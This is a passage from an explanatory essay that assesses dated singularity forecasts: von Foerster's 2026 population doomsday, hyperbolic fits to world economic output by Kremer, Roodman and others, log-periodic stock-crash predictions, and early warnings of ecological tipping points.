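People, unlike neutrons, may react to a forecast. On this view, the prediction failed because people heeded the warning. Ta Nea's *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026), a Greek newspaper report published on that day, reproduces a widely shared post saying the 1960 forecast "helped prove itself wrong". The authors had proposed halving the birth rate, and today's rate is slightly less than half that of 1960.

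The match is impressive, but it shows only that the remedy was a good one. Showing that the forecast led people to adopt it would require evidence that the article, or at least the wider alarm about population, changed how many children people had. The growth rate peaked within a few years of publication, and a journal article, however famous, could hardly have changed the world's birth rate that quickly on its own.

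A weaker version is more plausible. Warnings like the article's may have encouraged governments to pay for family planning or loosen the law. The article was one of many such warnings, and eight years later the biologist Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* reached a far larger audience. The equation appeared in textbooks, before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 and in a 1971 abortion case at the United States Supreme Court. It is hard to say how much difference the warnings made, because incomes, schooling and child survival were changing at the same time and would have reduced births anyway. A fair test would compare countries that heeded the warnings with countries that had similar incomes and schooling but did not.

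In November 1960, a housewife in Nova Scotia wrote to von Foerster after reading Time's coverage of the article. MacEachern found her letter in von Foerster's papers. She was pregnant again in middle age, with two teenage daughters and a part-time job, and she told him that overpopulation would soon take care of itself if women were allowed to have only the children they wanted. She needed reliable contraception and a change in the law, not an equation to persuade her to have a smaller family. A single letter can't represent the world's parents, but it describes a way for birth rates to fall in which the forecast plays almost no part.

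Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she said, and he kept the correspondence until he died. MacEachern suggests that he may have been betting that people would avoid disaster once women were free to decide, and considers him "proven right". That judgement is about von Foerster's remedy and does not support his doomsday date.

### What the date was for

Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the human race would breed itself to infinity in 66 years. He wanted to show, in a way that would attract attention, that a population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. He was responding to a debate between optimists, who trusted technology to feed everyone, and pessimists, who expected famine. He agreed with the optimists about food, but argued that because technology would keep up, nothing would limit the population. Our great-great-grandchildren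 would therefore be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, though in an early draft he had them choking.

Read this way, the argument is sound, because population growth had to stop following the curve before 2026. It did so decades earlier. The formula could not show whether famine, war, crowding or smaller families would cause the change.

The article mentioned space travel as a proposed escape, but only to joke that the travellers could not have permits to come back. Von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, took the idea seriously and concluded that settling other worlds could not solve the problem even with perfect technology. Even if ships spread out at the speed of light, the volume they reach grows only with the cube of time, and a population growing at any steady percentage rate eventually outgrows it.

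"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" proposed that people build a "peoplo-stat" instead of waiting for nature to intervene. This control, an idea drawn from cybernetics, would hold population constant as a thermostat holds a room's temperature. The paper listed measures that others had suggested, such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children, without committing to any. It treated the choice of population level as secondary to the harder problem of keeping the population there.

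No one has built a population thermostat. The birth rate has halved, as the 1960 paper recommended, but death rates have also fallen, so the population is still growing. The UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline slowly. Popular Science reports that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births. A thermostat would correct for too few births as well as too many, but the changes that slowed growth were not aimed at a particular population, so they don't guarantee that the decline will stop at one.

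## Fitted singularities in world economic output

World population fell away from its hyperbola in the 1990s, but the economy has kept growing faster than population. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas in ancient times a doubling probably took thousands of years. Economists also have a theory of why growth should speed up as an economy gets larger, so the case for a hyperbola in output doesn't depend only on the shape of the curve. In the best-known fits, output becomes infinite around 2050.

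### More people, more ideas

The theory starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a physical object such as a plough. One discovery can therefore raise output everywhere. The economist Simon Kuznets pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more of the geniuses who make discoveries.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that technology limits population. When people learn to grow more food, more of their children survive, until income per person is back at subsistence. In its simplest form, with L for population and A for technology, the model has three parts:

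1. Output per person stays at subsistence, so total output is proportional to L.
2. Output is also proportional to (A·L)^(1−α), where α lies between 0 and 1. If technology stands still, twice as many workers produce less than twice as much, because they share the same land.
3. Technology improves at a percentage rate of B·L, where B is a constant, so twice as many people improve it twice as fast.

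The first two parts together make L^α proportional to A^(1−α). Population must then grow (1−α)/α times as fast as technology, in percentage terms, and putting in the third part gives

dL/dt = ((1−α)/α)·B·L²

This is the growth law with an exponent of 2 that von Foerster's group found by fitting a curve. Here it follows from assumptions that economists can check separately.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years and found that, for most of history, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Technology had advanced furthest in the connected lands of Eurasia and Africa, which had the most people, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This comparison doesn't depend on fitting a curve through time, but it has only four cases, and they differed in climate,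 crops and much else.

The infinity in Kremer's model depends partly on the form of its equations. Kremer adapted them from the demographer Ronald Lee, who made growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology. In Lee's version, growth can keep accelerating but never becomes infinite at a finite date, even though the underlying account of people and ideas is the same.

The loop broke when its first assumption, that more output means more people, stopped holding. Birth rates fell and people used extra output to live better, so more output no longer automatically means more inventors.

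Growth could still accelerate if people invested output directly in research. David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives a worked example in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4 units. In the next generation each input grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. A generation later, output reaches 1,764. It has grown fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have doubled every generation.

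Most economists use models that don't behave this way. Robert Solow's standard model from the 1950s assumes that technology improves at a constant rate set outside the model, and growth then settles to a constant rate too. Roodman objects that this assumes the steady growth it is supposed to explain. Charles Jones, another growth economist, gives a better explanation. He argues that ideas get harder to find, so a steadily growing population produces steady technical progress rather than acceleration. But American population growth slowed from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew by a fairly steady 1.7%. Jones's account fits these figures only if something else made up the difference, such as longer schooling or a rising share of people working in research, both of which did increase but can't do so forever.

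### Two dates near 2050

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, placed the singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. Their data were United Nations population estimates for the years 0 to 1998, estimates of world output by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and several stock market indices.

The margin of ten years came from the population data. A plain hyperbola fitted to them reached infinity in 2078. The physicists then added oscillations that speed up towards the singularity, a method from their work on market crashes. This moved the date to 2056, although a second solution gave 2079. They repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, most of them with points removed from one end. Seven gave similar dates. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, gave a clearly different result, so someone using the method in that year would not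 have predicted 2052.

They did not estimate a date from world output because the data points were few and fluctuated widely, and many different curves fitted almost equally well. Instead, they chose the dates 2040, 2050 and 2060 in advance and checked whether the data followed a hyperbola ending at each one. All three fitted satisfactorily, so the output data are compatible with 2052 but do little to single it out.

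Johansen and Sornette wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", and did not expect anything to become infinite. They compared the process to a coin spinning down on a table, whose motion speeds up until friction abruptly stops it. By their dating, population growth had peaked in 1970, some 80 years before the singularity. They took this slowdown as a sign that the transition had begun, since 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

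That reading makes the forecast hard to test, because faster growth would fit the curve and slower growth would fit the transition to a new regime. The possible regimes included a severe recession, an economy in balance with nature, and the settlement of other planets with a further singularity centuries later, so almost any history of the next few decades would match one of them.

Roodman's own fit is easier to test. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and an equation that allows for chance:

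growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is gross world product, s and δ are constants, and B is the growth law's exponent minus 1, so larger economies tend to grow faster whenever B is above zero. This B is not Kremer's. The shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars, which can delay all later growth. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so the main term in the growth rate doubles each time output grows to about three and a half times its previous level.

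He had hoped the random shocks would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. In the fitted model, however, the chance of avoiding one was about 1 in 10^69. The median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Like the margin on the 1960 population date, that range does not include uncertainty about the form of the growth law.

Roodman tested how well the model would have forecast history. For each observation, he fitted the model only to earlier data and calculated the percentile of the predictions at which actual output fell. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all low. The model would have underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and overestimated it in recent decades.

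Without the shocks and δ, the time left before the blow-up is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. A blow-up 28 years after 2019 therefore requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which works out at only 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, the same equation takes about fifty years to blow up, which puts the date around 2070. Starting from 2%, which is more typical of rich countries, it takes about ninety years.

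The date also depends on which data go into the fit:

| Data used by Roodman | B | Median blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, roughly one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 1 million BCE, roughly one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| The same period, using DeLong's estimates | 0.52 | 2022 |

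One of these dates has already passed. The first and fourth rows use the same series with different end points, so they show how the forecast changed as new data came in. In 2000 the predicted blow-up was 31 years away, and in 2019 it was still 28 years away. Fitting the same model to population instead of output gives a date of 2175, presumably because of the worldwide fall in births.

### How much do the ancient figures matter?

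A common objection to these fits is that figures for the ancient economy are mostly guesswork. Roodman's starting value of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE comes from multiplying an estimated 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. For most later dates before 1500, he filled gaps in the income figures by assuming that income rose with population. Scholars have often copied or adjusted one another's population estimates, so the fact that published estimates rarely differ by more than 30% is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems.

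Population estimates for still earlier periods are less reliable. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) dismissed the usual estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE as "forty year old speculations" and substituted newer ones. Roodman checked one of the replacements, a figure of half a million people taken from a 1984 article. Multiplying the article's own figures for inhabited area and population density gives 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to the article's author, the author readily assumed that it contained a mistake. Roodman went back to the older estimates.

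Errors in the level of ancient output have a fairly small effect on the fitted singularity date. When Roodman divided the oldest figures by about 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050. Multiplying them instead moved it to 2043. But this test assumes that all the figures are wrong in the same direction. It also can't show what happened between them, and the first two are 5,000 years apart. Growth that came in bursts would look the same in such a series as growth that accelerated smoothly.

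The choice of starting point is also a problem. When Roodman fitted the model to the full million years and ran it forward from the beginning, about 98% of the simulated histories never took off. Either humanity was very lucky or one equation can't describe the whole million years. Roodman leans towards starting in 10,000 BCE, partly because he thinks language changed how ideas spread some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. That reason is sensible, but if language could change the equation, later inventions might have changed it too.

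### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson proposed that history is a sequence of separate modes, each with its own constant growth rate. His model adds three exponentials, which he identified with hunting, farming and industry. All three are present from the start, but the faster ones begin too small to notice. For example, suppose one part of an economy begins at a millionth of the size of the rest but doubles a hundred times as often. After about twenty of its own doublings it overtakes the rest, and from then on the whole economy grows at its pace.

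At a coarse scale, a sequence of increasingly fast exponential growth modes is hard to distinguish from a hyperbola. Suppose output doubles every thousand years for ten doublings, then every ten years for ten doublings, and so on, with each mode a hundred times faster than the one before. The modes last 10,000 years, 100 years, one year, less than four days, and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into just over 10,101 years, so the sequence ends on a definite date even though the growth rate is constant within each mode. Hanson also plotted world output against the time remaining until 2050. According to Johansen and Sornette, he got a reasonably straight line, as a hyperbola would give, with ripples where the mode changed.

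The two readings differ most about the present. If output follows a hyperbola, its growth rate should be rising now, whereas if the world is in the middle of a mode, the rate should be steady until a new mode overtakes it. The errors in Roodman's forecasts fit the second reading better. A switch from farming to industry would make output exceed forecasts based on earlier data, and a curve fitted through the switch would then predict an acceleration that never comes. American patents follow a similar pattern. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) shows the number of patents climbing rapidly until about 1860 and then settling into exponential growth.

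The three exponential modes match the historical revolutions, but they require six parameters (three starting sizes and three growth rates), while Roodman's equation has four. Because there are so few reliable observations before 1800, the modes' better fit could come partly from the extra parameters.

The forecast for the next mode is much weaker. Each of Hanson's modes grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, and he suggested that the next would double the economy's size in a matter of days. The latest doubling took 19 years, so a hundredfold speed-up would cut the doubling time to about ten weeks. Three modes provide only two such jumps, too few to show how large a third would be or that one will happen.

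### What happens if growth comes in steps?

A finite-time singularity requires feedback that acts continuously, with no delay. Real innovations take time to spread. Bellina and colleagues also fitted hyperbolas to population and output, but they note that models with separate time steps never reach infinity. Each step adds a finite amount to a finite number. They conclude that researchers should be careful about using these singularities to make predictions.

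Growth in discrete steps never reaches infinity in finite time, but the steps may not slow growth much. Under the growth law with an exponent of 2, a quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows 2% a year becomes infinite in year 50 if it grows continuously. If it grows in yearly steps, it reaches only 18 in year 50, but it is nearly 600 by year 55 and has passed a million by year 57. Ten-year steps cause a longer delay, with the quantity only about 4 in year 50 and not past a thousand until year 90. The time people take to adopt new technology therefore greatly affects the date of the acceleration but doesn't prevent it.

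Limited natural resources could reverse accelerating growth. Roodman simulated an economy that reinvests its output in people, capital, skills and technology, then added natural resources that recover slowly and shrink as output grows. Adding them brought the explosion in output forward by about a thousand years, but as it approached, the economy used up its resources and output crashed to zero. The simulation shows that such growth can end in collapse. It is not a forecast, because the people in it never change what they invest in, even as the resources run out.

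His simulations also contain the other kind of threshold. In the version without resource depletion, capital, skills and technology all start at the same low level. If that level is 0.03117, the economy stagnates for centuries and then takes off. If it is 0.03107, about a third of a percent lower, wear and decay exceed investment and the economy never escapes poverty. Roodman takes all this as evidence that the world economy is unstable and could spike, plunge or do both. This conclusion is more defensible than the date, but people can't tell from it which outcome to prepare for.

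### Output that buys researchers

Artificial intelligence is relevant to the argument because it could restore the broken link in Kremer's loop, between output and the number of inventors. Higher output once led to more inventors because more food meant more people. If machines can do the work of researchers, a richer economy can build more of those machines, even if the population does not grow.

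We can use the equations in Roodman's paper to work out how much difference this would make. The main obstacle to acceleration is that ideas get harder to find. The parameter φ measures how the productivity of research spending changes as technology improves. If φ is −1, each time technology doubles, a dollar of research buys half as much new technology. If φ is −3, it buys an eighth as much. Roodman calculates from American data for 1930 to 2015 that φ is about −3.

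In his illustrative economy, where output is reinvested in workers as well as in capital, skills and research, growth can keep accelerating as long as φ is above −9, so even the steep American decline does not stop it. But if the number of workers doesn't depend on output, the same equations give a limit of about −1.6. The American figure is below that limit, so growth settles to a constant rate that depends on population growth. If population stops growing, economic growth eventually stops too.

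On these numbers, whether growth is steady or runaway depends on whether output can buy workers. The exact limits shouldn't be taken too seriously, because Roodman chose the model's other values for illustration. Still, the calculation answers the objection that population has more than quadrupled since 1880 without speeding up growth in the leading economies. If ideas get harder to find, even steady growth may require more and more researchers. Growth can accelerate only if the number of researchers rises faster as output rises, and that stopped happening when richer people began having smaller families.

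AI would not necessarily have the same effect as a growing population did. A trained program can be copied in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a child, so the feedback loop through AI could be much faster than the one through population. But each copy needs chips and electricity, and people may refuse to hand over some kinds of work. Thorstad's bottlenecks would also remain if machines could do research but not the other jobs that a growing economy needs. In the model, the share of output going into each kind of investment is also fixed. In practice, owners of machines would invest more if the returns were high, and governments might restrict them if the consequences were alarming.

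The historical curve cannot show when machines will be able to replace researchers. Most of the acceleration in the data comes from centuries when extra output led to a larger population. Extending the curve to 2047 assumes that this feedback loop still works, but the argument that only AI could cause explosive growth starts from the fact that it doesn't. The fit's prediction of explosive growth in the 2040s is therefore not evidence that AI capable of causing it will arrive by then. That date depends on progress in AI, and historical output figures contain no information about that progress.

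## Dated forecasts of stock market crashes

The physicists behind the 2052 date had first used their method on stock market crashes. A forecast for 2052 takes decades to check, but markets produce new bubbles every few years and new prices every day. Researchers have therefore often tried to date the end of a bubble, and one group sealed its forecasts in advance so that outsiders could check them.

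### Buying by imitation, selling by rule

Nobody can look up the true worth of a share, so traders watch one another. When a price rises, early buyers profit, others copy them, and the extra buying raises the price again. Brée and Joseph (2010), in *Fitting the Log Periodic Power Law to financial crashes*, describe a simple model of this imitation. Each trader buys or sells based on what neighbouring traders are doing and a private opinion that varies at random. When imitation is weak, the private opinions mostly cancel out. As imitation approaches a critical strength, a small push can move a large part of the market, and at that strength all the traders take the same side. Brée and Joseph point out that the model's inventors assumed, without giving a justification, that imitation strengthens smoothly during a bubble.

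Feedback can also push prices down. In the 1980s many American funds used portfolio insurance, a rule for selling shares, or contracts tied to them, as prices fall. Suppose a fund worth $100 million must not drop below $90 million, and keeps five times its margin above that floor in shares. Its margin is $10 million, so it starts with $50 million in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $5 million. Its margin is now $5 million, so it can hold only $25 million in shares. It must sell $20 million of the $45 million it has left, which lowers prices for every other fund following the rule.

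On 19 October 1987, selling by funds that used portfolio insurance hit a market already falling, and the Dow Jones index of leading American shares lost 22.6% in a day. If this selling had a loop gain of 0.5, an initial fall of 4% would grow to 8%. At a gain of 1 or more, prices would keep falling until the funds had nothing left to sell or other buyers stepped in. Portfolio insurance can't fully explain the crash, since prices also crashed that month in countries where few funds used it.

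### The log-periodic power law

Didier Sornette, a physicist at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, and his colleagues describe the price during a bubble with a formula called the log-periodic power law:

ln p = A + B·τ^m + C·τ^m·cos(ω·ln τ − φ)

- p is the price, and ln p is its natural logarithm.
- τ is the time left until the critical time, T.
- A is the value of ln p at T.
- B is negative and sets how far ln p lies below A one unit of time before T, ignoring the oscillations.
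- m, a number between 0 and 1, sets how sharply growth accelerates.
- C sets the size of the oscillations.
- ω sets how closely they follow one another.
- φ shifts their timing.

The price stays finite at T, unlike population in the doomsday equation, but its growth rate becomes infinite. If m is 1/3 and the oscillations are ignored, the growth rate quadruples each time τ falls to an eighth of its previous value. The oscillations also speed up. With ω at 6.4, a typical value, each lasts about 2.7 times as long as the next, so peaks might come 270, 100, 37 and 14 days before T. A forecaster who has seen the first few peaks can extrapolate to the date on which they converge.

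*Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2011) defines the critical time, T, as the end of the bubble, which is "often but not necessarily" when a crash occurs. In this model, investors know that a crash is possible and stay only if the price rises fast enough to pay them for the risk. If a crash would take 20% off the price and has a 1% chance of happening this week, they need an expected gain of 0.2% if it doesn't happen. As the risk grows, the price has to rise faster. But the total probability of a crash before T stays below 1, so the bubble may level off instead. The formula doesn't describe prices after T.

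It also doesn't apply to crashes caused by outside news. Sornette and colleagues report that of 49 exceptionally large falls in various markets, 25 followed bubbles, 22 had outside causes and two belonged to a long Japanese decline. They summarise this as about two thirds of crashes coming from within the market, but the share is about half on these figures, or 61% if we count only the main share indices.

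### Two early bets

The first evidence for the formula came from past crashes. In *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit (1999) examined eight crashes between 1929 and 1998. They knew of no major crash in the previous two decades that followed a long bubble but lacked the pattern. This is a weak test because an investor also needs to know how often the pattern appears when no crash follows.

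In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues (1999) disclosed a failed forecast. In May 1995 Sornette told one of them, the fund manager Jean-Pierre Aguilar, that the formula pointed to a crash in Japanese government bonds at the end of the month. Aguilar bought $1 million of options that would pay off if prices fell. The crash did not happen, and he avoided a loss only by carefully trading out of the position.

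Supporters preferred to cite October 1997, when a similar bet on American shares paid five to one. Laloux and colleagues explained how that forecast worked using the low points of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The first three intervals between lows were 403, 182 and 97 days, each roughly half the one before, so the next should have been about 48 days. It was 44. By the same pattern, another low should have followed about 20 days later, but none came. The index rebounded the day after the October fall and reached a new high within about a month. Laloux and colleagues concluded that one success and one failure prove nothing either way.

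### The Financial Bubble Experiment

Sornette's group accepted that tests on past data can be biased, because researchers keep adjusting their methods. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) set out to test whether they could recognise a bubble before it ended, and whether they could date its end better than chance.

Every week they fitted the formula to thousands of price series and selected those that matched it best. They fitted each series over many periods, which gave a spread of critical times, and used the middle 60% of these as the forecast window. At first they published only a digital fingerprint of the file containing the forecasts, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. They released the file itself about six months later, so readers could check that no one had changed a forecast or removed a failed one.

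The group opened the first four forecasts in May 2010:

| Asset | Window for the end of the bubble | What the forecasters reported |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 Oct to 29 Nov 2009 | Hit. Growth stopped in the window, and an 11% fall came after it closed |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 to 25 Feb 2010 | Hit. The price fell 13% in 68 days |
| European corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009 to 16 Jan 2010 | Growth had slowed one to two months before the forecast |
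| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 to 16 Mar 2010 | Unclear. A 12% fall, then a strong recovery |

None of these was a crash on the scale of 1987. The group had said that such events are too rare to test within an academic career. It also admitted that it had not defined success in advance, so the forecasters themselves decided afterwards which forecasts had succeeded.

In the second round, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) named seven bubbles and gave dates for four. For the third, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) sealed a file in November naming 27 bubbles, 25 of them with dates, and opened it in May 2011. They gave the forecasts "somewhat subjective" scores of 1, 0 or −1. Of the 25 dates, 15 scored 1, five scored 0, three scored −1 and two have no score.

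The 25 forecasts were not independent, so 15 hits are weaker evidence of skill than they seem. At least 20 of the assets had a major correction within three days of the last price the group used, so a single shock across many markets could account for most of the hits. The group also published wider windows, meant to have a 90% chance of containing the end of the bubble, and 23 of these had already opened by the day of that last price. Most of the forecasts therefore amounted to saying that a bubble was ending around that day. To show skill, the group would have needed to compare its results with those from picking fast-rising assets and guessing the same dates for all of them.

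### Unstable dates and false alarms

Brée and Joseph tested the formula on the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's main share index, which had 11 crashes between 1970 and 2008 by their definition. In seven cases, the best fit had values of m and ω within the ranges that Sornette's group regarded as typical of a bubble before a crash. But the group had set those ranges after seeing most of these crashes. Of the three crashes the group had not used, only the one in 2007 had a best fit with both values within the ranges.

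For 2007, the best fit gave the right day. But Brée and Joseph fitted prices up to the peak, and an investor at the time could not have known that it was the peak. Very different dates can also fit the same prices almost equally well. For the 2000 crash, the best fit put the critical time 290 days after the peak, while another fit, with a typical error only 5% larger, put it nine days after.

Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, showed that this would happen even if the theory were true. They generated 1,000 artificial price series from the formula and added noise like that in Hong Kong before the 1987 crash. The average of the 1,000 estimated dates was accurate from about 60 trading days ahead. But a forecaster has only one price series, and for a single series the standard deviation of the estimated date was about half the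 time remaining. With 60 trading days to go, the 95% range runs from today to 120 trading days from now. If the same proportion applied to the 2052 date, its standard deviation would be about 25 years, although population estimates have a different kind of noise.

Graf v. Bothmer and Meister (2003), in *Predicting critical crashes?*, measured how often the formula gives a false alarm. They fitted it 4,761 times to overlapping periods of about three years in the Dow Jones index between 1912 and 2000. Only four falls in those 88 years (1929, 1932, 1933 and 1987) met their definition of a crash. They counted an alarm as correct if a crash followed within a year.

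| Rule for raising an alarm | Alarms | Followed by a crash |
|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 4.8% |
| The formula fits closely | 1,804 | 4.0% |
| The critical time is less than a year away | 2,015 | 6.7% |
| ω is between 7 and 13 | 882 | 9.0% |
| The implied risk of a crash is never negative | 372 | 25.8% |
| Both of the last two conditions | 120 | 54.2% |

A close fit predicted crashes no better than chance, because the formula also fits quiet periods closely. The critical time, the one parameter meant to give the date, did only slightly better. Graf v. Bothmer and Meister regarded the 54% as strong evidence for the theory, but they chose the range for ω after seeing where it clustered before these same crashes. They also acknowledged that the combined rule did not directly predict the crashes of 1932 and 1933, so the 65 correct alarms come mostly from the periods before two crashes.

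Sornette and colleagues conceded the criticism that in more than half of 30 published fits, the curve slopes downward for part of the bubble, which in their theory would require a negative chance of a crash. They called this objection "well taken and convincing", and suggested that only some bubbles follow the theory's rule about risk. If so, the formula can still be used, but the theory doesn't explain why it fits many of the bubbles.

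Filimonov and Sornette proposed a better search procedure for the unstable fits in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2011). It can find the best fit more reliably, but if two dates far apart fit noisy prices almost equally well, the forecaster still won't know from the search which one is right.

Feigenbaum (2001), in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, found that the oscillations before October 1987 are not statistically significant without the last year of data. This is weak evidence against the theory, under which the signal should be strongest near the critical time, but it means that the formula could not have given an investor more than a year's warning of that crash.

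More recent work has extended the method but has not settled whether it can predict crashes in advance. In *Real-time prediction and post-mortem analysis of the Shanghai 2015 stock market bubble*, Sornette, Demos and colleagues present that year's Chinese crash as a success for their automated forecasts, but a single success chosen after the event has the same weakness as the October 1997 example. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) applies the formula in hindsight to a 2020 crash and a 2023 bubble in Tehran. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025) adds measures of investor sentiment and media attention. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which examines whether AI shares are in a bubble, warns that this kind of model can fit past data too closely and needs transparent validation.

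### When traders believe the date

A crash forecast can also fail because enough traders believe it. Suppose they believe a share will fall from $150 to $100 on 1 June. Nobody will want to own it on 31 May, so the price will fall that day. Anyone who foresees this will sell on 30 May. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the day of the forecast, so the price falls early and the forecast is wrong.

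People may also have reacted to the population forecast, but a change in birth rates takes years to affect the total. Traders can react to a crash forecast within minutes, and those who sell first lose the least.

Sornette's theory avoids the contradiction by leaving the crash uncertain. Traders who know the critical time can still hold the share if its price rises fast enough to compensate them for the risk, but they can't all know the day of the crash itself.

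Sornette's group kept its forecasts secret partly to avoid speculation. MIT Technology Review (2010) suggested that if many analysts bet on the same signal, their bets might calm the market, but it was more concerned that predictions of a collapse, accurate or not, would set off violent falls. Secrecy protected the experiment from both effects. It also means that even a perfect record would show only that the method works when nobody acts on its forecasts.

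The evidence that markets contain amplifying feedback is much stronger than the evidence that anyone can predict the date of a crash. Brée and Joseph cite Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1989), who found that most of the 50 largest daily falls in share prices between 1946 and 1987 did not follow important news. Sornette's group also did better at recognising bubbles than at dating them. In the third round, it judged 24 of 27 bubbles to be real and 15 of 25 dates to be good, but it had no independent definition of a bubble to check against.

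A warning that a market is fragile is also easier to act on than a predicted crash date. Investors can borrow less and regulators can require banks to hold larger reserves without knowing when a crash will come. If these precautions prevent it, the warning may still have been correct.

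## Early warnings of collapse in lakes and ocean currents

Ecologists and climate scientists also look for signs that a system has become fragile, but they measure how quickly it recovers from small disturbances rather than studying prices. The method appeals to them because it needs only a long enough record of the system's fluctuations, not a detailed model. Some have used such a record to predict when a major Atlantic current will collapse.

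### How a clear lake turns murky

In a clear, shallow lake, sunlight reaches the bottom and plants grow there. The plants help keep the water clear by holding the mud in place and sheltering water fleas, which eat algae. Phosphorus from farms and sewage feeds the algae. At first the lake hardly changes, because the plants and water fleas make up for the extra nutrients. But as algae increase, less light reaches the bottom, so fewer plants grow, more mud comes loose and even less light gets through. At some level of phosphorus, the lake can no longer stay clear, and the plants die off and the water turns murky.

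Suppose this tipping point comes at 100 micrograms of phosphorus per litre. Cutting the level back to 95 won't restore the lake, because the water is now too dark for plants to grow. The level might have to fall to 50 before enough light gets through. Between 50 and 100, the lake can be either clear or murky, depending on its past. Ecologists call this hysteresis. *Generalized Mechanism Model for Ecosystem Hysteresis*, published in January 2026, describes a way to estimate the return threshold from data on the collapse alone, but its model doesn't include time, so it can't predict when either shift will happen.

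Not every ecosystem has a threshold. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large survey of field data in which researchers could rarely detect a threshold response to a small change in conditions. Most studies of ecological tipping points rely on models, partly because long, reliable records are scarce. A lake manager therefore can't assume that a particular lake has a threshold.

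### Why recovery slows

Near a stable state, a small deviation y usually shrinks in proportion to its size:

dy/dt = −λy

Here λ is the recovery rate, and a deviation halves in 0.69/λ units of time. If λ is 1 per day, half the effect of a storm on the lake is gone in about 17 hours. If λ is 0.25 per day, that takes almost three days. In the picture of a ball in a valley, recovery slows as the valley gets shallower, which is called critical slowing down, and λ reaches zero when the valley disappears.

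Researchers can seldom disturb a whole lake and time its recovery, but the weather disturbs it constantly. Suppose these random disturbances add σ² per unit of time to the variance, V, which is the average squared deviation. Each deviation shrinks at rate λ, so its square shrinks at rate 2λ, and recovery removes 2λV per unit of time. The two effects balance when

V = σ²/2λ

Successive readings also become more alike. After an interval Δt, recovery leaves a fraction exp(−λΔt) of the first deviation, and the disturbances since then have nothing to do with it. The correlation between the two readings is therefore

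ρ = exp(−λΔt)

When λ falls from 1 to 0.25, the variance quadruples, and the correlation between readings one unit of time apart rises from 0.37 to 0.78.

The earlier tipping-point equation, dx/dt = a + x − x³, shows when these signs appear. Its recovery rate is 3x² − 1, and the low state disappears when the push, a, reaches about 0.385.

| Push, a | Share of the way to the threshold | Recovery rate, λ | Variance compared with the start | Correlation at unit interval |
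|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.00 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.19 | 49% | 1.36 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.30 | 78% | 0.86 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.38 | 99% | 0.19 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Halfway to the threshold, the variance has risen by only about half. Most of the increase comes at the very end.

A short record may not reveal even a large increase in variance. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen of the University of Copenhagen, in their work on the Atlantic, use a formula that puts the relative error in a measured variance at about √(2/λT), where λ is the recovery rate and T is the length of the record. As λ falls, the variance rises, but so does the relative error, because successive readings become more alike and each adds less information. A 28-day record gives an error of about 27% when λ is 1 per day and 53% when λ is 0.25 per day.

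### The whole-lake experiment

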